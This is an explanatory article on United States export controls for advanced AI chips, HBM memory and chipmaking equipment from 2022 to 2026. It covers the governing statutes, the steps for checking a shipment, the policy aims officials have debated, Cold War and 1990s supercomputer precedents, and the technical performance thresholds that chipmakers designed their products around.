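# United States export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment

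## The law, the agencies and the order in which a shipment is checked

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, the memory they use and the machines that make them, chiefly to keep all three out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, enforces the restrictions and writes them as amendments to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a much older set of rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. A company that wants to send a controlled item to a restricted place or buyer needs a licence from BIS, which may refuse to grant one.

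### Chips, foundries and memory

An AI chip is a processor that carries out enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. Nvidia, an American company, sells most of them, and AMD is its best-known American rival. Both firms send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. For the most advanced AI chips, the foundry has mostly been TSMC of Taiwan.

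Foundries name each generation of their manufacturing process by a "node" in nanometres, such as 16, 7 or 3. A smaller number means smaller transistors, and so more computing from the same area and power. The number once described a physical length but is now closer to a brand name, which makes it hard to use in a regulation. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* therefore defines the "16/14 nanometer node" as the one shown under that label in a 2016 industry roadmap. A logic chip (one that computes rather than stores data) counts as an "advanced-node" chip if its maker used that node or a smaller one, or if its transistors are non-planar, meaning they stand up from the silicon surface.

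A fast processor sits idle unless data reaches it quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies data faster by stacking memory dies, joining them with vertical connections called through-silicon vias, and placing the stack beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM.

Few firms make leading-edge chips because a factory costs tens of billions of dollars and much of the skill comes only from running one at high volume for years. The supply of chipmaking tools is just as concentrated. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Washington therefore has a short list of companies to regulate, but many of them are not American, and much of the law described below exists to deal with that.

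### The statutes behind the rulebook

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which became law on August 13, 2018 as part of an annual defence bill. According to the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), the President must control exports of items under US jurisdiction, whether the exporter is American or foreign. The President must also control what Americans do anywhere in the world to support certain activities, such as missile programmes and the work of foreign military intelligence services. Congress widened that last item to foreign "military, security, or intelligence services" in a December 2022 amendment, which is noted in a later edition of the U.S. Code.

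The Secretary of Commerce, acting for the President, keeps the list of controlled items and a list of foreign parties who threaten national security, and may attach conditions to licences or revoke them. BIS may not charge a fee to handle an application, and must keep licensing records from the public unless the Secretary finds that release is in the national interest. This is partly why outsiders know so little about who has received what. A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The statute sets the civil penalty at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

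US agencies normally have to propose a rule, take public comments and then wait before the rule takes effect, and people harmed by the rule can challenge it in court under the Administrative Procedure Act. ECRA exempts BIS from nearly all of this, and that exemption has shaped the chip controls more than any other provision. One committee in each chamber of Congress is still entitled to advance notice of amendments, and companies facing a civil penalty still get a hearing.

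Before 2018 the EAR rested on temporary legal authority. Their original statute, the Export Administration Act of 1979, was temporary, and Congress let it lapse for good in 2001. Presidents kept the regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a President regulate foreign commerce after declaring a national emergency, and they renewed the declaration every year. ECRA carried the existing regulations and licences over into permanent law. BIS still cites IEEPA beside ECRA as authority for its chip rules. Weapons proper fall under a separate statute, the Arms Export Control Act. *The U.S. Export Control System* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) describes this act and other export control statutes.

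### Rules, letters and guidance

Most of the chip controls were issued as interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented. Companies disliked this. Some told BIS that the October 2022 rule was too complex for all but a few specialists, and one said that BIS itself had not seemed ready to explain it. BIS (2023) replied in the follow-up rule that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts. That is a good reason for issuing the first rule quickly, but it does little to help the companies that had to comply with it. BIS took a year to publish its answers to the 43 comments on the chip provisions, and it simplified the main chip entry at the same time.

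A final rule is equally binding, but the agency does not have to invite comments on it. In January 2026, BIS used a final rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), to loosen its policy on some chips for China.

The quickest instrument is the "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular product or customer. ECRA allows this "by specific notice", and BIS does not publish the letters. Nvidia learned from such a letter in April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. The administration reversed course three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

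Guidance is BIS's account of how it reads or enforces existing rules. It formally creates no new law, but it can determine whether a rule is enforced, as the AI diffusion rule shows. BIS issued that rule in January 2025 to set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and most companies were due to comply from May 15, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days before that date, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General to decide whether the announcement, a press release, was itself a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

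The diffusion rule had also moved an older requirement, covering foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, into a new part of the EAR. Exporters asked whether that requirement had lapsed too. On May 31, 2026, a year after the press release, BIS stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it had not. BIS formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule only on November 19, 2026, in an interim final rule that the law firm Morrison Foerster summarised in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For the 18 months between the press release and the rescission, nobody could tell what BIS required by reading the regulations alone.

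### Checking a shipment

The following three definitions come from BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts as an export. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country, so a server can need a new licence even if it stays in the same building.

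Under BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, an exporter works through up to 29 steps. A hypothetical shipment illustrates the main ones. A company in Texas wants to ship servers containing Nvidia's H200 chip to a data centre in Germany operated by a subsidiary of a cloud company in Shanghai.

Everything in the United States is subject to the EAR, and items of US origin remain so wherever they go. A foreign-made item can also be subject to the EAR if it contains more than a set share of controlled US content (the de minimis rule) or if US technology, software or equipment helped to make it (the foreign direct product rule). The Texas servers are subject to the EAR, and whether they need a licence depends on the remaining checks.

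The exporter classifies each item under an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and is responsible for mistakes, though it can ask BIS for a ruling. The first digit of the ECCN gives one of ten categories, with 3 for electronics and 4 for computers. The letter gives the type of item: A for equipment and components, B for production equipment, D for software and E for technology. Advanced AI chips are 3A090, and computers containing them are 4A090. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed that also accounts for the bit length of each operation. Unlisted items fall into a residual class called EAR99 and usually need no license.

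To check the destination of most items, the exporter consults the Country Chart, a grid of destinations against reasons for control, where an X means that the item needs a licence. For AI chips, the regulations name the destinations directly. As of November 2026, they are countries that BIS groups together over national-security, missile or arms-embargo concerns, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. China is in Country Group D:5, the arms-embargo group. Germany is in none of these, so the destination does not trigger a licence requirement for the Texas company. Chips that pass through Frankfurt on the way to Shanghai are treated as an export to China.

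The exporter checks who the buyer is and who owns it. It screens every party against the government's lists, including the Entity List of foreign parties who need a licence that BIS often refuses. The German operator may not be on any list, but since November 17, 2023 BIS has also applied a headquarters test to advanced AI chips. An order from a company whose ultimate parent is based in Macau or a D:5 country needs a licence even when the chips are going somewhere else. This requirement applies to the Texas company.

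The exporter next considers what the buyer will do with the goods, because certain uses require a licence even for EAR99 items. Whether the requirement applies often depends on what the exporter knows. The EAR's definition of "knowledge", as quoted by the blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement, includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about, and BIS infers that awareness when someone consciously disregards the facts or avoids learning them. An exporter who sees no "red flags" may still take the customer's word, so a careful smuggler tries to place an order that looks ordinary. BIS's examples of red flags include a customer who turns down installation that is included in the price, and an order for 120-volt equipment in a 220-volt country. Once a red flag appears, the exporter has to ask questions, and it may not tell its sales staff to steer customers away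 from the subject.

If any of these answers means the shipment needs a licence, the exporter looks for a licence exception, a standing permission in the EAR for shipments that meet stated conditions. Exceptions mostly lift requirements based on the item and its destination. For instance, no exception overrides an order barring a named person from US exports.

No exception is available, so the Texas company must apply for a licence. Its prospects depend on the licence review policy, which BIS publishes in advance. A presumption of denial means the applicant should expect a refusal, while case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy also take part in the decision. The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review of H200s going to a customer located in China if the exporter meets a list of conditions, but the same chips going to a Chinese company's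 subsidiary in Germany face a presumption of denial.

An exporter that receives a licence reports the licence number and the ECCN in an electronic customs filing and keeps the records for five years.

### Timeline, October 2022 to November 2026

- **October 7, 2022:** BIS releases an interim final rule on AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China.
- **January 18, 2023:** BIS publishes a rule extending those controls to Macau.
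- **October 25, 2023:** BIS publishes two interim final rules, one on chips and one on equipment, with most provisions effective November 17.
- **April 4, 2024:** BIS publishes corrections and clarifications to both.
- **September 6, 2024:** An interim final rule adds certain chipmaking tools and technology for a newer transistor design.
- **October 2, 2024:** BIS opens its validated end user programme, a form of advance approval, to foreign data centres.
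- **December 5, 2024:** BIS publishes an interim final rule on HBM, further equipment and foreign-made tools.
- **January 15, 2025:** BIS publishes the AI diffusion rule.
- **January 16, 2025:** BIS publishes the foundry due diligence rule, on chips that foundries make for outside designers.
- **April 2025:** BIS requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 in China.
- **May 13, 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule, and warns companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips.
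- **September 2, 2025:** BIS publishes a rule ending validated end user status for Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China.
- **September 30, 2025:** BIS publishes the affiliates rule, extending end-user controls to affiliates of certain listed companies.
- **November 10, 2025:** BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) halts the affiliates rule until November 9, 2026.
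- **January 15, 2026:** A final rule moves the H200 and comparable or weaker chips for China to case-by-case review, on conditions.
- **May 31, 2026:** BIS issues guidance confirming the headquarters test.
- **November 19, 2026:** An interim final rule restricts remote access to AI chips, adds five countries to the licence requirement and rescinds most of the diffusion rule.

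## Deciding what the controls are for

Before BIS can set a performance limit, officials have to decide what the controls should prevent Chinese buyers from doing. They have given several answers since 2022, and each implies a different limit. A limit meant to keep chips out of weapons laboratories could leave most commercial sales alone, while one meant to keep Chinese firms buying from Nvidia has to allow fairly good chips.

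### Denying military uses

The official reason for the controls is military. In its October 2023 rule, BIS wrote that advanced chips and supercomputers help China develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, and that AI models trained on those chips can improve the design and use of all these. The agency called its approach "calibrated" and said it did not want to interfere unduly with trade.

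An official with only this aim would set the limit at the performance that weapons designers and intelligence services need, and would rely heavily on checking buyers. This aim is the narrowest and the easiest to defend to allies, but it can also support a very strict policy. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Senator Elissa Slotkin (2025) argued that every chip sold to China narrows the gap between the two countries' militaries, and compared the sales to President Truman handing the Soviet Union nuclear material for bombs.

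AI chips have far more uses than nuclear material, though. According to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), the Defense Department has identified Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, three of China's biggest internet companies, as having ties to the Chinese military. Barring buyers with such ties to prevent military use would rule out most large sales, but allowing them to buy would mean BIS has to trust that the chips will stay on civilian work.

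Many weapons also run on chips far below any performance limit set for AI chips. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), President Biden's adviser said that sanctions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment. Sullivan meant this as proof that export controls hurt their targets, but it also suggests that an army can do a lot with ordinary chips.

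### The size of the lead

Sullivan's speech also contains the best-known statement of what the controls are for. He said earlier policy had used a "sliding scale" on which the United States needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". Under that policy, the limit rises whenever American firms bring out something better. If a new generation arrives every two years and the gap is two generations, Chinese buyers always get technology about four years old. American firms keep the income from their older products, and Chinese firms have less reason to accept a worse local substitute. But a buyer can often make up for older chips by buying more of them, and a gap counted in generations doesn't measure what the older chips can do.

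Three weeks before BIS released its first AI chip controls, Sullivan rejected the sliding scale, saying that for advanced logic and memory chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The argument was that other technologies depend on computing, which drives military modernisation and discoveries in nearly every science, so a lead in chips becomes a lead in many other fields. On this view, the limit should stay fixed as American technology advances, so that the gap widens every year.

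"As large as possible" gives officials no point at which to stop adding controls. Almost any chip is of some use to a rival economy, and the phrase sets no limit on what American companies and allies should give up. In practice, BIS controlled far less than the phrase would allow and left ordinary processors alone. The 2022 formula lacks the "clear definition of success" that Sullivan, writing in *Foreign Affairs* after leaving office, said Washington needs to prevail in the rivalry with China.

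### Slowing frontier AI in China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seldom describes slowing China's frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) as an aim in itself, but some of its rules are hard to explain without that aim. Its diffusion rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), added a control on the weights (the numbers learned in training) of certain advanced models. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, described the November 2026 remote-access rule as the latest step to limit China's ability to train its best models on American chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster similarly described the controls since 2022 as part of an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier models, civilian as well as military.

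A developer spreads a large training run over thousands of chips, so an official with this aim should care about total computing power as much as the quality of each chip. John Moolenaar (2025), the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, proposed in an August letter to Lutnick that BIS hold China's total AI computing power, from domestic and imported chips together, to 10% of America's. Otherwise, he warned, the United States risked "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". His proposal would also let cloud companies rent chips to Chinese customers only up to the performance allowed for sales.

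The letter does not explain how it arrived at 10%, but its figures allow a rough estimate of what the cap would permit. It put American deployment in 2025 at about 14 million AI chips and Huawei's output at no more than 200,000. If all chips were equally powerful, 10% of that deployment would be 1.4 million chips, leaving room for about 1.2 million imports. Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's best, so the real figure could be quite different, but even a cap as low as 10% could allow many imports.

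With this aim, officials don't have to guess which application will turn out to be dangerous. A very capable model could help with weapons design, hacking and intelligence work, and Moolenaar added that China could sell AI-enabled weapons to Iran. But the same shortage of computing power also holds back Chinese medicine and science. The cap would be hard to administer too, because BIS would have to estimate Chinese production, stockpiles and smuggling. And developers keep finding ways to get more out of each chip, so a fixed amount of computing power is an imperfect limit on what a model can do.

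### Keeping Chinese buyers dependent

In July 2025 the administration let Nvidia resume selling the H20 in China. Commerce Secretary Lutnick defended the decision on CNBC, saying he wanted to sell China enough "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*). The stack is the chips and the software that programmers use to run their work on them. For a team with years of code written for Nvidia's software, switching to Huawei's would be slow and expensive. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said the same day that the United States should not sell China its best chips but should take market share from Huawei (Lowe 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). When Huawei loses an order, it loses both revenue and users who would have found faults in its products.

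Lutnick offered two tests for which chips to sell, and they set different limits. One was that China gets the "fourth best" American chip, and the other, in Quartz's fuller account of the interview, was to "keep one step ahead of what they can build". The first limit rises with every new Nvidia product, even if Huawei makes no progress, while the second rises only when Chinese chipmakers improve. Three days after the interview, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) complained in a letter that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Huawei and other Chinese firms could make.

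Moolenaar's August letter proposed a procedure for applying "one step ahead". Each year the intelligence agencies would assess the best chip that China can make in commercial quantities. BIS would then allow sales of American chips that are at most marginally better, judged by TPP, performance density, memory bandwidth and the speed of the links between chips. This would give Chinese buyers a reason to stay with American chips while adding as little as possible to China's capability. The limit would depend on the assessment, which Beijing could try to influence by exaggerating what Huawei can do.

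Buyers' dependence on American technology gives Washington leverage only if it is willing to cut off the supply at some point, and buyers who expect a cutoff will prepare for it.

### Does denial speed up Chinese self-reliance?

This objection applies to every aim that involves withholding chips. A Chinese cloud company that can buy from Nvidia has little reason to help Huawei fix a weaker product. Once the company can no longer buy from Nvidia, its money and its engineers' time go to Huawei. In 2023, BIS published a version of this objection from a member of Congress, whose constituent expected foreign products, some of them Chinese, to replace American ones. The agency replied that it shared the concern about the United States acting alone and would keep its rules focused, but this does not explain why foreign products would not replace American ones.

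The House Select Committee on the CCP had a better answer. Moolenaar argued in the committee's letter that American and allied controls on chipmaking machines had prevented Chinese firms from making cutting-edge chips in volume, however much demand they had. He also cited a *Financial Times* report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its latest model on Huawei's chips. This evidence dates from 2025, and the argument holds only while the machine controls remain effective.

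China's push for self-reliance also began before the chip controls, and selling chips has not ended it. Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders* reported that China had been trying to move away from foreign chips for several years, and that it stepped up the effort after Lutnick's "addicted" remark, which Chinese leaders found insulting. The objection is still right about private companies. Many would have kept buying from Nvidia, and denying them its chips pushes them towards Huawei. How much that matters depends on whether Huawei can get enough chips made to serve them.

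### The aim as of late 2026

The administration has not settled on one aim. In the January 2026 rule on the H200, BIS cited maintaining "technological superiority" and said its conditions were meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States. That is a much weaker goal than Sullivan's, since a lead of any size would meet it. One condition caps a product's total shipments to China and Macau at half of its American shipments, a far looser limit than a 10% share of all computing power.

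In a November 2026 interview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said President Trump had made it "very clear" that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the H100 (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and the Commerce Department had by then approved sales of hundreds of thousands of H200s and comparable AMD chips. Two days after the interview, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) restated the policy's two aims, which are to promote American technology around the world and to keep sensitive technology from threatening national security. Within a week of the interview, Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", PBS News reported.

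### COCOM, Toshiba and Wassenaar

During the Cold War, Western governments jointly made a similar choice about the Soviet Union. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, which met in Paris and was not based on a treaty. By the end it had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They kept common lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. Every member had to agree to add an item to a list or to allow an exception for a particular sale. The United States could therefore block a French or Japanese sale of listed goods, but it needed French and Japanese consent to lengthen the lists.

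The weak point was that each government still issued its own licences and policed its own companies. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large computer-guided milling machines, and the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg supplied the controllers for them. The export papers described the equipment as a simpler type that COCOM allowed. Soviet shipyards could use the machines to cut smoother propellers, which make submarines harder to hear. An employee of a Japanese trading company reported the sale to COCOM, and the affair became public in 1987. American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, though the Soviet navy had other sources of help and historians still argue over how much the sale contributed. Congress imposed trade sanctions on both companies in 1988, and Japan and Norway tightened their enforcement.

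COCOM closed in March 1994, when its members no longer had a common enemy. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. China is not a member. Members still agree on control lists by consensus, so Russia can block additions, but each member decides for itself whether to license a sale, and none can veto another's decision. A Wassenaar control on AI chips would have needed Russia's consent, so the United States acted alone in October 2022 and then began persuading the few governments whose companies mattered.

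### Supercomputers and the rising limit

The closest precedent for a limit on AI chips is the control of supercomputers in the 1990s. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), using a formula rather than tests on real programs. GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's auditors, pointed out that the rating showed a machine's raw power but not its actual performance in a given application.

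In January 1996 the Clinton administration raised the level up to which most computers needed no export licence from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS, and sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Tier 1, which was mostly Western Europe, needed no licence. Tier 3 contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exports there needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 for civilian buyers. Tier 4 countries were under a near-total embargo. The limits then rose five times in six years. The table gives them in MTOPS, with the civilian figure for Tier 3 where there was a separate military one.

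| Date | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| August 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | merged into Tier 1 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | – | 190,000 |

The Tier 3 limit grew 27-fold. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) attributed the increase to "rapid technological advances in computing capability". Processors for ordinary desktop computers and servers were improving so fast that a limit written for supercomputers soon covered office computers. In 1999 Apple ran an advertisement boasting that the government had classified its new desktop computer as a weapon.

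Buyers could link many weaker computers into a cluster that did the work of a controlled one. By December 2000, GAO had concluded that clustering made the controls ineffective and that MTOPS was an "outdated and invalid" measure. Foreign competition was not the cause. GAO's 1998 testimony, *Export Controls*, had found that subsidiaries of American manufacturers dominated the overseas market, and that Tier 3 countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from anyone else. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with a measure in weighted trillions of floating-point operations per second.

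GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) also found that the President's case for raising the control threshold to 190,000 MTOPS focused on how available such computers were, and called for a more thorough analysis. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998 required the President to assess more than availability, including military uses. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the White House was still not fully meeting the law's requirements.

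### Which lessons carry over to AI chips

The problem of clustering carries over most directly to AI chips. An AI data centre is a cluster, so a limit on each chip does not limit the total computing power a buyer can assemble from chips just below it. This is the best argument for counting total computing power, as Moolenaar proposed. GAO's complaint about justifications also applies to the H200. When BIS loosened its policy on that chip, it published conditions for the sales but no assessment of what China's military could do with the chips.

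The Toshiba case is also still relevant because the United States depends on other governments to catch false paperwork. Tang reported that Singapore confirmed in November 2026 that it had investigated possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia, which may have gone on to another country.

The pressure to keep raising the limit is weaker now than in the 1990s, when any computer shop sold the parts of a supercomputer and companies in several countries could make good processors. American dominance in finished machines therefore gave Washington little control. Data-centre AI chips are specialised and expensive, only a handful of foundries and memory makers can produce them, and the most advanced of those factories all need machines from ASML. Washington can maintain a limit without COCOM's 17 votes if the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan cooperate, though any one of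 them could seriously weaken it by refusing. The advantage lasts only until Chinese firms can make comparable chips in volume. BIS would then have to choose between raising the limit and keeping one that mainly reduces American companies' sales.

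## Setting the technical limits for chips and memory

No physical feature sets an AI chip apart from other processors. A gaming card does the same kind of multiplication as a data-centre chip, and almost any computer can run a small AI model. To control AI chips, BIS had to choose properties that an exporter could look up and set a limit for each. It published the limits, so chip designers knew exactly what they were, and Nvidia responded each time with products just below them.

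### The October 2022 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the first test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence for China only if it both had a processing score of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions together.

The processing score was the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS) multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. A processor can usually do twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, so multiplying by bit length keeps the score from depending on which speed the maker advertises. Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip of 2020, does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992 either way. The limit was 4% below that score, and the A100's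 links ran at exactly 600 GB/s.

BIS considered link speed because chips that share a training run have to exchange results constantly, and slow links leave them idle. Fast links therefore suggest that a chip is meant for large clusters. The link-speed condition also kept gaming cards outside the controls. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which went on sale that same month, scored more than 5,200 but could exchange data at only about 64 GB/s.

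The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, on processing speed and link speed, so Nvidia avoided it by slowing the links between chips. In November 2022, Nvidia introduced the A800 for China, an A100 with its links cut to 400 GB/s. The H800 followed in 2023, with 400 GB/s instead of the 900 GB/s of the H100, the A100's much faster successor. Both kept the full processing speed that matters for AI. The rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the restricted link speed, so a software lock would not have been enough. Nvidia said that nobody could reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit.

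Slower links between chips hindered training only slightly. Engineers can arrange a training run so that the chips exchange less data, or exchange it while calculating. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. By October 2023, BIS had already concluded that some chips outside its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and it dropped the link condition.

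### Total processing performance

The October 2023 rule replaced the processing score with total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can calculate D = A × B + C. The industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so the formula for total processing performance (TPP) multiplies MacTOPS by 2. If a chip contains several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs. If it can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

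For the H100, Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is 989.5 MacTOPS. The TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a model. BIS uses the lower figure, which is for "dense" calculations, in which the chip skips nothing.

The new formula also clarified how to measure bit length. In 2022 BIS had defined it as the length of the longest input or output of the operation. AI chips often multiply 8-bit numbers and add the results to a 32-bit running total, so under a literal reading this could count as a 32-bit operation and score four times as high. Companies complained that the score could be calculated in several ways. The 2023 definition counts only the inputs to the multiplication. BIS also removed separate formulas for analogue circuits and artificial neurons,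 so the chip limits now refer only to digital processing units.

TPP is a theoretical peak, calculated as if every part of the chip were busy. The exporter takes the speed from the manufacturer's manual or brochure. The old MTOPS rating for supercomputers had the same weakness. But a company can use TPP to classify a well-known chip in minutes without testing it. The method works badly for an unknown design. Since January 2025, BIS has presumed that certain foundry-made chips are controlled unless someone shows otherwise.

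### Performance density

A limit on TPP alone would be easy to avoid by making smaller chips. Suppose Nvidia cut the H100's design into quarters and sold them separately. Each quarter would have a TPP of 3,958, comfortably below 4,800, and a buyer could purchase four and get nearly the same computing power. BIS added performance density to stop this:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

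A quarter of an H100 has a quarter of the total processing performance (TPP) and a quarter of the area, so it has the same performance density as the whole chip. The applicable area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

The rule sorts chips into two paragraphs of ECCN 3A090. A chip falls under a paragraph if it meets the criteria in either of that paragraph's rows in the table.

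| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

BIS did not explain the figure of 5.92, but it is close to the A100's performance density of 6.0. A chip with a density of 5.92 needs 811 square millimetres to reach a TPP of 4,800, about the size of the largest AI dies. The second row therefore covers smaller chips that match the A100's performance per square millimetre.

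Splitting a chip still avoids the controls if the pieces are small enough, because neither paragraph covers chips with a TPP below 1,600. An H100 split into ten would give pieces with a TPP of 1,583 each. Connecting ten separate chips takes much more power and equipment than connecting four, and loses much more speed, so the rule discourages this approach but doesn't prevent it.

Paragraph .a covers the chips that worry BIS most, and paragraph .b covers weaker ones that a well-funded developer could still use to train large models. The 2023 rule required a licence for both but also created a licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, for exporting data-centre chips in paragraph .b to China. The exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and the other agencies then have 25 days to refuse. The exception does not cover military buyers.

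### The limits applied to seven chips

The next table applies the formulas to seven Nvidia products, using the company's advertised peak rates for dense 8-bit operations. The B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, joins two very large dies. Its area and density are estimates because Nvidia has not published an exact die area. The formulas do not use memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory.

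| Chip | TOPS × bits | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2023 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 × 8 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 3A090.a |
| H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 3A090.a |
| B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 | 8,000 | 3A090.a |
| L4 | 242.5 × 8 | 1,940 | 294 | 6.6 | 300 | 3A090.a |
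| RTX 4090 | 660.6 × 8 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | 1,008 | 3A090.a, with an exception |
| H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 | neither paragraph |

The density limit covers the L4, a small, low-power card for running models in data centres. The L4 has less than half the A100's TPP, but it falls under the strictest paragraph because its performance is high for the size of its die. A limit on TPP alone could not have covered it without also covering the H20. The H100 and H200 have identical results even though the H200's memory is over 40% faster.

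### Why the H20 fell outside

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 minimum in the first row of paragraph .b. The second row has a lower TPP minimum of 1,600 but also requires a density of at least 3.2, and the H20's is 2.9. The chip also falls well short of both rows of paragraph .a.

The highest TPP a single die could have without falling under 3A090 was just below 2,400, and the H20 reached almost 99% of that. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs an area of more than 750 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2. Above 2,400, the density has to stay below 1.6, which takes at least 1,500 square millimetres, and current chipmaking machines can't print a die larger than about 858.

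The H20 uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100 but delivers only 15% of its TPP. The disabled circuits still count towards the chip's area, which lowers its performance density. The density limit made avoiding the controls expensive, because Nvidia had to use a full-sized die for a much slower chip. But BIS had dropped its 2022 condition on the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full 900 GB/s.

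The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the entry for computers, 4A090, to cover a machine if any single chip inside exceeds the limit, without adding the chips together. A server with eight H20s was therefore not covered, although its combined total processing performance (TPP) of 18,944 is higher than that of an H100. BIS does add up TPP in its November 2026 rule on remote access, where the threshold for a data centre's service to Chinese-owned customers is 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. That equals about 760 H100s.

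### Gaming cards and other chips outside data centres

Slow links had kept gaming cards outside the controls, so when BIS removed the link condition, it added a note to 3A090 to keep them out. The note excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800, whatever their density, if the maker neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. Without it, many gaming cards would have needed a licence because they use the same efficient processes as AI chips.

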